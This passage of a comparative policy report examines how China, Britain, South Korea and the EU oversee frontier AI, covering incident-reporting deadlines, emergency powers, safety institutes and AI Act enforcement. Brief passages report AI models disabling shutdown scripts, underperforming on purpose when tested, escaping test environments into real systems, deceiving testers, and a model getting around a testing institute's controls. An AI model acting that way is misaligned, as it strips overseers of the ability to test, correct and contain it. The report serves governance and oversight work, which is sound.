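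The third version, TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), treats the danger as a present one. It describes reports of models that changed or disabled shutdown scripts to continue a task, performed worse on purpose when they noticed they were being tested, or broke out of isolated test environments and intruded into real systems. It also warns that AI may be starting to improve itself faster than people can predict or control.

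The frameworks are not legally binding. In May 2026, the CAC and other bodies issued more specific guidelines on AI agents. Developers are to improve their ability to detect, block and recover from improper behaviour by agents, and users should keep the final say over an agent's decisions. Anthropic has suggested placing independent monitors inside AI companies. China has not proposed this, though its standards let developers hire outside assessors.

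Official views of the danger also differ. Xi said in July 2026 that AI should always remain under human control. According to AI Safety in China, a major state-affiliated think tank had earlier ranked loss of control as a medium-to-low priority because it thought the risk unlikely in the near term.

### Reporting an incident within hours

Since 1 November 2025, Chinese law has set short deadlines for reporting cybersecurity incidents. Huanqiu's *《国家网络安全事件报告管理办法》答记者问* (2025), an interview with a CAC official, gives the deadline at each level.

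| Who has the incident | First report | Report to the national level, for the two most serious grades |
|---|---|---|
| Operators of critical infrastructure | 1 hour, to the agency protecting that infrastructure and the police | 30 minutes |
| Central government bodies | 2 hours, to their own cyberspace office | 1 hour |
| All other operators | 4 hours, to the provincial cyberspace office | 1 hour |

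Most AI companies probably belong in the last row, so Beijing should learn of a serious incident within five hours. California gives developers 15 days to report one unless lives are in imminent danger.

The rules divide incidents into four grades, and operators must report the top three. A breach involving the personal information of more than a million people is enough to reach the lowest reportable grade, according to Morgan Lewis' *China Issues New Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Framework* (2025). An operator that does not yet know the cause can report the basic facts first and the rest within 24 hours. It must submit a full analysis within 30 days of resolving the incident, according to the translation in China Law Library's *National Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Administrative Procedures*.

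The provincial office has the same kind of motive for silence that Wuhan's officials had. It must report only the two most serious grades of incident to Beijing within the hour, so an office that wanted to avoid embarrassment could grade an incident one level too low. The rules try to prevent this by making officials accountable for failing to report. Companies face heavier penalties if a late or false report leads to serious harm, and prompt reporting can earn them leniency. Anyone can also bypass the province by contacting a national hotline or website, but the rules don't protect employees whose company objects.

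China's narrow definition of a reportable incident limits what the central government will learn about AI. An incident must have harmed a network, an information system or data, and had a negative effect on the country, society or the economy. An AI-assisted attack on a hospital would count, though the hospital might not know that AI was involved. The definition would exclude a model that deceived its testers without damaging anything, or one that gave someone useful advice on growing a virus.

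California's law has nearly the opposite gap. It can cover a model deceiving its developer but misses many cyberattacks that injure nobody. Combining the two definitions would cover much more than either does alone.

No public evidence shows how many AI companies have reported incidents under the Chinese rules. The absence of published cases could mean that no serious incidents occurred, that serious incidents occurred but fell outside the definition, or that the authorities kept the reports secret, as California does with individual reports.

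### AI as a national emergency

China's National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases as dangers to monitor and prevent. This made AI part of an emergency system that Zhang and colleagues describe as having four phases. Officials prepare for a disaster, watch for early signs, contain it, and afterwards repair the damage and learn from it. In September 2025, TC260 issued guidelines that apply these phases to generative AI. They define ten categories of incident and four levels of severity, cover AI-generated cyberattacks and tampering with models, and recommend automatic monitoring of user prompts and model outputs.

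The government already has strong legal powers for the third phase. The Emergency Response Law allows it to requisition private property in an emergency, which could include a company's servers. The Cybersecurity Law allows the State Council to approve temporary limits on communications in a particular area during a major threat to public security. If a model were copying itself between data centres in one province, Beijing could cut the province's connections without asking a court. The authorities did something similar for political reasons after the 2009 riots in Xinjiang, when they cut off most of the region's internet access for about ten months.

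Such powers could also hide an emergency from the public, because people inside the affected area could no longer report what they saw.

An amended Cybersecurity Law took effect in January 2026. It commits the state to strengthening the monitoring, assessment and oversight of AI risks, but this statement of policy gives AI developers no specific new duties. The amendment also raised the maximum fine under the law to 10 million yuan, or about $1.4 million. In November 2026 the legislature amended the Emergency Response Law and 14 other laws, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). The announcement did not explain the changes.

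Zhang and colleagues argue that the first two phases are the weak part of the system. Current rules require an assessment before release and reports of incidents, but developers do not have to decide in advance what they would do if a model became dangerous. They recommend that China require "frontier safety policies", in which a company names the capabilities that would make a model dangerous, tests for them regularly, and commits to specific safeguards if a model reaches the threshold. For example, a company might promise to restrict access to any model that, in tests, helped novices grow a virus.

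This would give officials information they need to use the emergency plan, since they cannot respond to a dangerous capability that nobody has measured. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that companies might underreport their results and that the policies work best for dangers people can anticipate. They also expect gaps in response and recovery, which such policies mostly leave out.

Exercises can test an emergency plan but cannot guarantee that it will work. China rehearsed its response to an imported disease in July 2019, yet the reporting system still failed in Wuhan. No publicly known emergency has yet tested the AI plan on the scale it was written for.

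### OpenClaw

A smaller case tested China's response in early 2026, when an open-source AI agent called OpenClaw spread rapidly among Chinese technology companies and local governments. It could run continuously, make decisions and use other software on a person's computer. In February the industry ministry warned through its vulnerability database that attackers could take over the agent or that misleading instructions could make it act without authorisation. In March the national computer emergency team warned that it might misunderstand its user and delete emails or important business data. Central regulators moved to restrict its use in state-owned companies and government agencies, citing data security.

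The response took weeks, and several central bodies warned of the problem. It was also an easy case. The software was public and anyone could study it, so regulators did not depend on a developer to reveal the problem, and no local official had to admit a failure. The government was restricting its own agencies and companies, which is much simpler than ordering a private developer to give up its best product.

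### Quick removals and generous cities

Chinese regulators can remove AI products quickly. Around the start of August 2023, just before the generative AI rules took effect, Apple removed more than 100 chatbot apps from its Chinese app store. In the first phase of a campaign against AI misuse in 2025, the CAC took action against more than 3,500 AI products and removed about 960,000 pieces of content.

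Enforcement became stricter in 2026, driven mainly by new rules on labelling AI-generated content and rules for particular industries, according to China Briefing's *2026 AI Regulations in China* (2026). *China's CAC Moves to Active AI Enforcement in 2026* (Mills, 2026) reports that the CAC penalised the apps Jianying and Jimeng AI over labelling. An official in Beijing can see a missing label by opening the app, but would need access to the model, or a report from the company or the province, to find out whether a laboratory has weakened its safeguards against misuse.

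Provincial officials may not want to inspect AI companies closely, because Chinese cities compete for these companies, partly by paying for the computing power they need. In July 2025 Shanghai announced vouchers worth 1 billion yuan (about $140 million), most of them for computing. Shenzhen has offered up to 500 million yuan a year in vouchers for training models, and Hangzhou, home of DeepSeek, up to 250 million yuan a year for computing. Since an AI accident would mostly hurt people elsewhere, local officials may be even more lenient towards these companies than they were towards coal mines, where the victims were local workers, though there is no direct evidence of this so far.

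The central government also promotes the industry. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, which issues warnings about AI security, announced in October 2026 that a 60 billion yuan national AI fund had made a batch of investments, Caixin reported. Beijing might therefore be reluctant to discipline a developer it regards as a national champion, even if the province reported a problem promptly.

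### How scholars explain the Chinese system

Three older theories explain different parts of this arrangement. The first is "fragmented authoritarianism", a term Kenneth Lieberthal later used for what he and Michel Oksenberg described in *Policy Making in China* (1988), their study of Chinese energy decisions, including the Three Gorges Dam. Below the top leaders, authority is split between ministries and provinces. These have the same rank, so neither can give the other a binding order, and policy moves slowly through bargaining unless a top leader intervenes.

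AI policy partly fits this description. The State Council put an AI law on its legislative plan in 2023, but no draft had reached the legislature by November 2026. Disagreement between ministries might explain the delay, but leaders may also have chosen to wait to avoid burdening the industry. The system has moved quickly on narrower matters. The CAC issued its generative AI rules within nine months of ChatGPT's release.

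Sebastian Heilmann's *From Local Experiments to National Policy* (2008) describes how local officials try out policies and top leaders decide which ones to spread. Shenzhen and Shanghai both passed AI regulations in 2022, before any national AI law. But both laws were designed mainly to promote the industry, and Shenzhen's allowed companies to try out low-risk products for which no national standard existed.

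Local experiments in testing would help frontier safety more. The Shanghai AI Laboratory's evaluations are the closest example, and Zhang and colleagues suggest the central government could require developers nationwide to run them. That would follow the path Heilmann describes, but with a laboratory in place of a local government.

Xu's theory of regionally decentralized authoritarianism explains why Chinese regions try so hard to perform well. Xu likens them to largely self-contained divisions of a company. Because each has its own factories, farms and services, the centre can compare their results and promote the most successful officials, and a failed reform in one region does limited damage to the others. Frontier AI does not meet these conditions. Only a few cities have leading developers, so the centre has little to compare, and a failure in Hangzhou could harm people throughout the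 country. Beijing can count AI companies and investment when it judges local officials, but it has no similar measure of how well a city supervises its laboratories.

### Are China and the United States converging?

Wu's *Techno-Federalism* argues that the United States and China are partly converging on a fragmented way of governing AI. In both countries, technology companies supply knowledge and products that governments need, and they exploit local protectionism and differences between jurisdictions to influence the rules. Wu thinks national security is increasing their influence because governments now depend on them in a geopolitical contest.

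Wu wrote about AI in general, including computer chips and data centres, before the American laws on frontier AI took effect. For frontier safety, the strongest support for the argument comes from monitoring, because in both countries companies run most of the tests for dangerous capabilities and government testers cannot block a release. Zhang and colleagues also see a global convergence on frontier safety policies, though California, New York and the EU have written versions of them into law and China has not.

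Chinese and American rules require almost opposite things. Chinese companies must pass a government-approved assessment, mostly about content, before offering a chatbot to the public. American companies need no approval to release a model, but California requires large developers to follow their published plans for dealing with catastrophic risks. Zhang and colleagues cite Siddiqui and others' comparison of more than 40 policy documents, which found that American laboratories define and test for dangerous capabilities, while Chinese laboratories acknowledge the practice but have not adopted it systematically.

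The two systems differ even more in incident response and enforcement. A Chinese province must report serious cybersecurity incidents to the national regulator, while California may choose whether to share its reports with the federal government. California has also kept SB 53 despite federal opposition, but a Chinese province cannot keep a strict rule that the central government opposes. If Beijing decided that safety rules were slowing Chinese companies down, Zhejiang could not keep applying them to DeepSeek. Nor could a friendly province protect a company for long if Beijing decided to be strict.

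Wu's claim therefore holds for knowledge but much less for the power to give orders. Fragmentation in the United States includes the states' independent legal power, whereas in China it mostly means that officials under the same superiors have different jobs and different reasons to cooperate.

Chinese developers publish less, which makes it harder to compare how well the two systems work. According to a South China Morning Post report that Zhang and colleagues cite, DeepSeek has tested its models for self-replication and hacking skills without releasing the results. A company that publishes no test results may therefore still have run tests, but we can't assume that the results were reassuring.

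Foreign researchers can fill part of this gap, much as satellites exposed false pollution readings from Chinese cities. Chinese companies often publish their models' weights, so anyone with enough computing power can test them. In August 2026 Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot, got around the controls of a test environment at Britain's AI Security Institute, The Straits Times reported. Outsiders can run such tests only after a model's release, and a company that stopped publishing its weights could refuse them access.

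## Britain and South Korea: two unitary states with different laws

Britain and South Korea are both unitary states, but only South Korea has a national AI law with safety duties for the largest models. Britain does have one of the strongest government laboratories for testing such models. Comparing the two countries helps to separate the effects of state structure from the effects of legislation.

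### Britain's AI Security Institute

Britain founded the AI Security Institute in November 2023, when it hosted the first international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. According to its website, the institute has a budget of £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff, many of them from leading AI companies and universities. The November 2026 Budget added £500 million for frontier AI testing, AI-powered cyber defences and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils, but the announcement gave no separate figure for the institute.

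The institute's staff test whether models have dangerous skills and whether their safeguards hold up under attack. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a reprinted New York Times report, describes four experts trying to trick a chatbot into explaining how to make anthrax. When it refused, they turned to a custom algorithm. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) report in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that the institute's pre-release tests have found dozens of vulnerabilities. Several other national institutes also use Inspect, the testing software that the British institute publishes. Testing is close to what Hirshleifer called a best-shot good, one whose supply depends on the largest single contribution, so other countries benefit from work that Britain pays for.

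No law requires a company to give the institute anything. Leading developers have voluntarily let it test unreleased models. But in 2024 a parliamentary committee raised concerns about reports that the institute could not get access to some models before release, according to Computer Weekly.

This access proved fragile in September 2026, when the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the institute until American agencies had tested them. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, reports that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director and that an official justified it by saying that "they're American companies". Anthropic had already withheld its Mythos 5.1 model from the institute. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, counted the September releases as the second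 time in a month that Anthropic had not submitted a model.

The White House dropped the request in October, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days. Even an interruption that short matters if it falls just before a release, when a bad test result could still change the company's plans.

The AI Security Institute has not asked for legal powers over developers. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), it says it is "not seeking to mandate requirements" and hopes to develop practices that could later become technical standards. It also warns that risks now emerge earlier, while companies are still developing a model. Tests shortly before release would catch these risks late, even if developers cooperated fully.

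### Two committees ask for legislation

In its 2024 election manifesto, the Labour Party promised binding rules for the few companies building the most powerful models. The new government repeated the plan that July, but no bill followed. A year later, a member of parliament asked whether the AI Security Institute would get statutory powers. The minister answered that expert regulators should deal with most AI systems "at the point of use" (Parallel Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025). This makes sense for a recruitment tool that an employer uses on British applicants, but it does little about a model that deceives its developers before anyone else has used it.

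On 14 September 2026 Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a dedicated AI bill and a new regulator. Its report, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), argues that the law is patchy and that developers can too easily pass liability to the organisations that use their systems. The committee wants to ban the most dangerous uses of AI and regulate others according to risk. Its main concerns are discrimination, privacy and remedies for people harmed by AI, so Parliament could pass much of what it recommends without giving the institute a right to examine unreleased models.

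A House of Commons committee addressed frontier models more directly two months later. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) identifies ten gaps in British safeguards, including the lack of:

- legal powers to get access to models
- a duty to report incidents
- a power to restrict or halt a model's deployment
- controls on how companies use models internally before release

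It also finds too little protection for whistleblowers. California's SB 53 covers both incident reports and whistleblowers, though imperfectly, so an American state has gone further on both than the national government of a unitary country.

*UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) describes a government struggling to agree on how far rules should go and which risks they should address.

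### The Manchester Compact

Prime Minister Andy Burnham, who took office in July 2026, wants international principles first. On 30 November he told the Liaison Committee, made up of House of Commons committee chairs, that Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), from the Prime Minister's Office, sets out four principles. People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and intervene. Developers should disclose risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks. AI should also serve the public good and stay out of the hands of bad actors.

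Burnham also announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair. Asked about an AI bill, he indicated that the international principles should come before further national legislation. The government has set no timetable for a bill, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). In its reply to the human rights committee, published ten days earlier, the government had stressed the role of existing regulators.

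There is a reasonable case for this order. Most frontier developers are American or Chinese, and the G20 includes both countries. A purely British rule might only lead companies to delay launching their models in Britain.

But the G20 works by consensus, and its agreements are not legally binding. Stan (2026), in *'Rise to this moment'*, reported in September that President Trump rejected global AI rules, although by October his position seemed to be softening. The target date for the compact is the G20 summit in November 2027, and Burnham acknowledged that governments might have to introduce safeguards sooner. Britain would also be asking other countries to accept quick incident reports and independent checks that it does not yet require from developers itself. It could introduce those requirements at home while it negotiates the compact. South Korea passed its AI law seven months after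 it hosted an international AI summit in Seoul.

### What Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland control

The Scotland Act 1998 does not list AI among the subjects reserved to the UK Parliament, but it does reserve most of what a frontier AI law would involve, such as national security, data protection, product standards and internet services. Wales's powers have similar limits. Northern Ireland controls its own employment law, so the UK government would normally seek the Northern Ireland Assembly's consent before extending new whistleblower protections there.

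The devolved governments have more influence over how public services use AI. All three run their own hospitals and schools, and Scotland and Northern Ireland also control policing. Scotland has its own commissioner to oversee how the police use biometric data such as facial images. But these powers give the devolved governments almost no control over how a company trains or releases a model.

Devolution matters more when something goes wrong. Under Britain's cybersecurity regulations, a hospital in Glasgow reports a serious attack to the Scottish government, one in Cardiff to the Welsh government, and one in Leeds to the health department in London. An attack on all three would look like three separate incidents unless each authority promptly told the National Cyber Security Centre, which covers the whole country. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, now before Parliament, would require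 organisations to report serious attacks within 24 hours. It covers essential services and their suppliers, so it would not require an AI developer to report that its model had deceived its testers.

### South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea's National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act on 26 December 2024 by 260 votes to 1, twelve days after impeaching President Yoon Suk Yeol. The act took effect on 22 January 2026. Much of it promotes the AI industry, with provisions on data centres, training data and support for small companies. It also requires companies to tell people when they are dealing with generative AI, and gives them extra duties for "high-impact" uses such as medical care, hiring and loan decisions.

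The Ministry of Science and ICT (information and communications technology) administers the act and wrote the rules for the largest models. The safety duties start at 10^26 computing operations, the same figure as in California and ten times the EU's. To be covered, a model must also use the most advanced technology and pose a broad and serious risk to life, physical safety or basic rights. These extra conditions leave the ministry more discretion than a computing threshold alone would.

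A developer above the threshold must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the model's life, have a system for monitoring and responding to safety incidents, and report the results to the ministry. Unlike the American state laws, the act sets no deadline in hours or days for reporting a particular incident, so the ministry might learn of an incident only in a routine submission.

The ministry can demand documents, inspect a company's premises if it suspects a violation, and order the company to stop or correct the violation. These powers go further than California's, since SB 53 gives officials no right to inspect a developer, but the act does not require a company to hand over an unreleased model for testing. South Korea has had an AI safety institute since November 2024, and the act gives the institute a legal basis, which the British institute lacks.

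| | Britain | South Korea |
|---|---|---|
| Law on frontier models | None | AI Basic Act |
| Access to unreleased models | If the company agrees | If the company agrees |
| Developers' duty to report on safety | None specific to AI | Results of risk management |
| Power to order changes to a frontier model | None specific to AI | Yes, for violations of the act |
| Maximum fine under AI law | None | 30 million won (about $20,000) |

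### A year without fines

The maximum fine under South Korea's AI Basic Act is tiny for a frontier developer. The country's privacy regulator fined SK Telecom, a mobile phone company, 134.8 billion won in August 2025 for a data leak, about 4,500 times that maximum. The ministry can fine a company for neglecting its safety duties only if the company ignores an order to comply.

The ministry also announced a grace period on fines of at least a year, so the earliest could come in January 2027. During that period, it would investigate only exceptional cases, such as those involving deaths or serious violations of human rights. It opened a help desk to answer companies' questions. Startup Alliance, a Korean industry group, surveyed 101 AI start-ups before the act took effect and found that only 2% had prepared a plan for complying.

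The first year is therefore better evidence of whether companies understand the act than of whether it makes models safer. Officials knew of no Korean model above the computing threshold when the act took effect. The developers most likely to exceed it are American, so the strictest duties apply mainly to the companies that South Korea would find hardest to compel.

### Speed, contact points and patchworks

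A unitary government can legislate quickly because it does not have to negotiate with regional governments over who has the power to act. Britain's Parliament passed an emergency banking law within days in February 2008. Frontier AI has not prompted the same urgency. The British government has had a large majority since July 2024 but has not introduced its promised AI bill. South Korean legislators proposed their first general AI bills in 2020, and one attempt to pass a law lapsed when the Assembly's term ended in May 2024. California passed SB 53 about nine months after its introduction in January 2025, although an earlier bill had failed.

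A unitary state may not have a single contact point either. At least 13 British regulators have responsibilities that touch on AI, and none specialises in it, according to Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told*. South Korea comes closer, since one ministry receives the safety reports and oversees the agency that handles hacking reports, but its privacy regulator is separate. A single contact point also does not ensure that companies report on time, and SK Telecom missed the 24-hour deadline for reporting its 2025 breach.

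Britain benefits from having one cyber agency. Burnham told the Liaison Committee that the National Cyber Security Centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November 2026 than in the previous six months combined (transcript in Byrne 2026, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*). Part of the increase may come from victims becoming more willing to report attacks or better at recognising AI, but a government that collected reports in separate regional offices might have taken months to notice the increase.

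The clearest advantage is that a frontier developer does not face different safety laws in different parts of the country, such as Scotland and Wales or Seoul and Busan. For the same reason, neither country has a backup if its national government abandons frontier safety. Scotland, for example, could not keep its own rules on developers in force the way California has.

### Developers in other countries

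Neither country's constitution gives its government authority over a laboratory in San Francisco. South Korea's AI Basic Act applies to conduct abroad that affects Korean users. Large foreign companies without a Korean address, such as those averaging at least one million daily users in South Korea, must appoint a local representative. The representative gives the ministry someone to contact and a company to fine, but has no control over what engineers do in California.

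But both governments can restrict access to their own markets. In February 2025 DeepSeek withdrew its app from Korean app stores at the privacy regulator's request, and restored it about two months later after changing how it handled personal data. In January 2026 Ofcom, the British communications regulator, began investigating Elon Musk's X after people used its chatbot, Grok, to make sexualised images of real people. X restricted the feature within days. Ofcom can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide revenue, a much stronger threat than a fine of 30 million won.

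In both cases, users in the country could see the problem. Hidden dangers are harder to deal with this way. Britain could bar companies by law from selling a frontier model until the institute had tested it. If the United States again wanted to keep the model from foreign testers, the company could obey both governments only by not selling it in Britain. Britain accounts for roughly 3% of the world economy and South Korea for less than 2%, so a company might accept losing either market.

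The American government has already gone beyond requests. In June 2026 it barred foreign nationals from two of Anthropic's models, and by July it was dictating which companies could use new ones, according to Constantin (2026), in *The White House is now deciding who gets access*. Britain still learns a great deal from what Washington chooses to share, such as a briefing for Britain's cyber agency on newly found cryptographic weaknesses, but Washington can stop sharing.

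A British law would have more force over Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters and many of its researchers in London. It could require the company to report internal tests and could protect employees who warned the government. Parliament could pass such a law without an international agreement, and it would give Britain a legal right to information about at least one leading developer.

The institute can test models whose weights are public without anyone's permission, but by then it can only warn people about a dangerous one.

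### Promoting and overseeing AI

In both countries, the people responsible for AI safety work closely with those who promote the industry. South Korea's science ministry enforces the AI Basic Act and also runs a programme to build national AI models. In August 2025 it chose five teams, led by companies including LG and SK Telecom, to receive computing power and other support. If one of their models exceeded the threshold, the ministry would have to regulate a project it had sponsored, a position similar to that of Japan's nuclear regulator before Fukushima.

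The ministry defends the act as the minimum regulation needed to build the public trust without which the industry could not grow. That aim explains the small fines and the grace period, but it does not remove the conflict of interest. An official who found a serious flaw in a sponsored model would have to report it to superiors who had promised the public that the programme would succeed.

Britain's AI Security Institute belonged until July 2026 to a technology department that also promoted AI. Burnham then abolished the department, and a new AI Taskforce took over responsibility for the institute, according to Verdantix's *Andy Burnham Has Centralized AI Policy Within His Office* (2026). The UK government's *AI to power change at the heart of government* describes the taskforce's job as transforming public services and increasing growth. In September, Jade Leung, the institute's chief technology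 officer, became its vice-chair and the taskforce's security adviser, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026).

British ministers reply that adoption and safety belong together, as Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, argued in evidence to the human rights committee in February 2026. The arrangement can also bring warnings to the top of government quickly. On 29 November the institute wrote to Burnham that AI capabilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them", though it stressed its uncertainty. Burnham read the passage to the Liaison Committee the next day and published the letter that afternoon. In Wuhan, by contrast, officials kept much more specific warnings from the public for weeks.

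A general warning is a fairly easy test of the institute's independence because it accuses no company. The government has signed cooperation agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and wants to use their products in public services. A harder test would come if, just before a major contract, the institute found that one of these companies had misled it. No law requires the government to publish such a finding, and the prime minister could change the institute's leadership or remit without asking Parliament.

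A unitary state can use an ordinary law to stop the same ministry from both funding AI models and regulating them. South Korea made a similar change for nuclear power in October 2011, seven months after the Fukushima accident, when it moved reactor safety from its science ministry to a separate commission. Its privacy regulator, which fined SK Telecom, is also independent of the science ministry. A similarly independent AI regulator would still have little power over American developers, but it would not have to judge models that its own ministry had paid to build.

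## The European Union: a central AI Office above national authorities

The European Union has the legal power over foreign AI developers that Britain lacks. Its AI Act, adopted in 2024, applies to any company that offers an AI model or system in the EU, wherever its staff work. The 27 member states account for about a sixth of the world economy, so a developer would lose far more by leaving the EU market than by leaving Britain's. The AI Office in Brussels supervises the models, while national authorities supervise most of the products that companies build with them.

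### Models and systems

The act regulates general-purpose models, such as the one behind ChatGPT, separately from AI systems, such as ChatGPT itself or a hiring tool that another company builds on the same model. Under the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 88*, only the European Commission, the EU's executive, may enforce the rules on models. Its AI Office carries out the enforcement.

Member states are mostly responsible for overseeing AI systems. Each has market surveillance authorities, which check products already on sale and can demand documents, test systems and impose fines. In *Enforcement of the AI Act*, a briefing from the European Parliament's research service, Marcelin (2026) describes enforcement as hybrid but notes that researchers still see it as mainly decentralized.

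The European Union's Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments that took effect in July 2026, extended the AI Office's authority beyond models to some AI systems (*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, 2026).

| What the rules cover | Who supervises it |
|---|---|
| General-purpose models | AI Office |
| Systems that a model's own developer builds on it | AI Office, with exceptions such as medical devices, critical infrastructure and courts |
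| Systems built into the largest online platforms and search engines | AI Office |
| Most other systems | National authorities |
| Organisations that use another company's system | National authorities |

Suppose a German company builds a hiring tool on an American model, and the tool rejects older applicants because of a flaw in that model. A German authority can make the company fix or withdraw the tool, but it cannot give orders to the American developer. The authority can ask the AI Office for information about the model, which the office must supply within 30 days, or ask the Commission to use its own powers.

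### What developers of the largest models must do

The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", the risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced models. The act presumes this risk in models above its threshold of 10^25 computing operations. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as having systemic risk, for example after an alert from its panel of independent scientists, according to the *Article 51* page of the European Commission's online edition of the act.

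A developer of such a model has four further duties, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* and Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55* set out. It must:

- evaluate the model, including by trying to break its safeguards
- assess and reduce systemic risks from the model's development, release and use
- report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay"
- protect the model and the computers that hold it from attack

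A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how to do this. Its safety chapter gives developers two days to file a first incident report if a model seriously disrupts critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. The theft of a model's weights counts as a cybersecurity breach even if nobody has been hurt, so developers must report thefts that California's law would not cover. CSIS concludes that the EU covers more models, risks and kinds of harm than any American state law.

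Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and OpenAI signed the code, but Meta did not. Signing does not prove that a company complies with the act, though a signatory can rely on the code to argue that it does. According to *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026), the Commission has said it will trust signatories more and send other companies more requests for information.

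### The powers that began in August 2026

Developers had to follow the rules on models from August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Christoph describes three powers that the AI Office can use in turn. It can demand documents, such as a company's test results. If those are not enough, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, with access to the source code. It can then require the developer to comply with the act, add safeguards, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

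The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, on ai-act-law.eu, lists withholding information, denying access to a model and ignoring an order among the offences. The percentage sets the limit for any company with a turnover above €500 million, so one with €20 billion could be fined €600 million, far above the limits in the American state laws.

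The AI Office prefers to start with less formal methods. The European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* calls technical discussions with companies its "first tool of choice" and reserves the new powers for cases where these discussions fail. But the Office soon used the first of those powers. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, reports that it sent formal requests on 24 August, with extra questions for developers of models with systemic risk. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents developers, had found supervision "very cooperative" until then.

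The office has also opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers, but EU law can do little to protect an engineer in San Francisco from dismissal.

### Late authorities and a small office

Member states had until 2 August 2025 to name their authorities and a single contact point for AI. By March 2026 the Commission's list had contact points for only eight of the 27, according to Marcelin. In August 2026, Gao's *欧盟AI监管进入"实质执法"阶段* still described the national arrangements as lagging behind the AI Office.

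Partly for this reason, the Digital Omnibus postponed the rules on high-risk AI systems. The rules for uses such as hiring and education moved from August 2026 to December 2027, and the rules for AI inside regulated products such as medical devices moved to August 2028. The European Parliament approved the package by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to its *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). The rules on general-purpose models kept their original dates.

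The central part of the act therefore started on time, while much of the national part did not. This is weak evidence that central offices are more efficient, because the high-risk rules also depended on technical standards that European standards bodies delivered late. Still, a system that needs 27 governments to prepare can be delayed in more ways than one that needs a single office.

The AI Office is also short of staff. The unit that evaluates models had 36 people when its powers began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Britain's AI Security Institute, which has no such powers, is much larger. Christoph cites a report in which the think tank Pour Demain recommended at least 160 people for supervising models by 2030. The Omnibus then gave the office more systems to supervise. It also promised "adequate resources", but subject to the normal budget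 process, so it guarantees no particular sum.

### Germany inside the Union

Germany is a federation, and its federal cabinet approved a bill in February 2026 that would make the Federal Network Agency, which regulates telecommunications and energy, the country's main AI supervisor. The federal financial regulator would oversee AI in banking.

Germany's 16 states still do much of the work closest to the public. Their inspectors check the safety of most products on sale, including medical devices. The states also run the schools and most of the police, and each has its own data protection authority. Several offices can therefore oversee the same AI system. Suppose a hospital in Munich uses a diagnostic device built on a general-purpose model, and an update to the model makes the device give dangerous advice. Bavarian inspectors could take the device off the market, and a Bavarian data protection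 authority would handle any leak of patient records. Only the AI Office could order the developer to correct the model, and it might not know about the problem until Bavarian authorities reported it.

Germany has a Permanent Conference of Digital Ministers to coordinate such work between the federal government and the states. Whittington and colleagues describe it as a response to years in which the states built separate digital services. It cannot make binding decisions, so it depends on ministers to put AI on the agenda and then do what they agreed. Germany's leaders also relied on agreement in their joint meetings during the pandemic, but they faced thousands of new infections a day. An AI problem that has hurt few people so far would put much less pressure on them.

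The weakness of the conference matters less for frontier models, because neither Berlin nor the states supervise them. The national government of Denmark, a unitary state, doesn't supervise them either. German federalism still affects how quickly someone notices harm from a model and reports it to Brussels.

### Why governments centralized only the models

According to the act's preamble, reproduced by SpringLex, central supervision makes the best use of expertise at EU level. Under national supervision, twenty-seven teams would have competed for the same few specialists and examined the same models. Harm that crosses borders is another reason to centralize.

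Experience with data protection also supported central enforcement. Under the EU's 2018 data protection law, a company deals mainly with the authority in the country where it has its European headquarters. For Google and Meta that country is Ireland, which gains jobs and taxes from them. Christoph argues that direct fines by the Commission avoid the fragmentation that slowed enforcement of that law, since some national authorities lacked resources or applied the law inconsistently.

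Centralizing the supervision of models was also politically easy. The Commission's 2021 proposal had no specific rules for models, and legislators added them only after ChatGPT's release, so no national regulator had to give up an existing responsibility. France, Germany and Italy resisted binding rules on models in late 2023, but they objected mainly to how strict the rules would be.

National authorities supervise AI systems in many areas because member states already had inspectors who understood toys, medical devices or banks, and because governments guard their control over police, borders and courts. The Omnibus kept these areas under national supervision even where one company makes both the model and the system. The euro area made a similar compromise in 2014, when it put only the largest banks under a central supervisor.

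### Is the procedure too slow?

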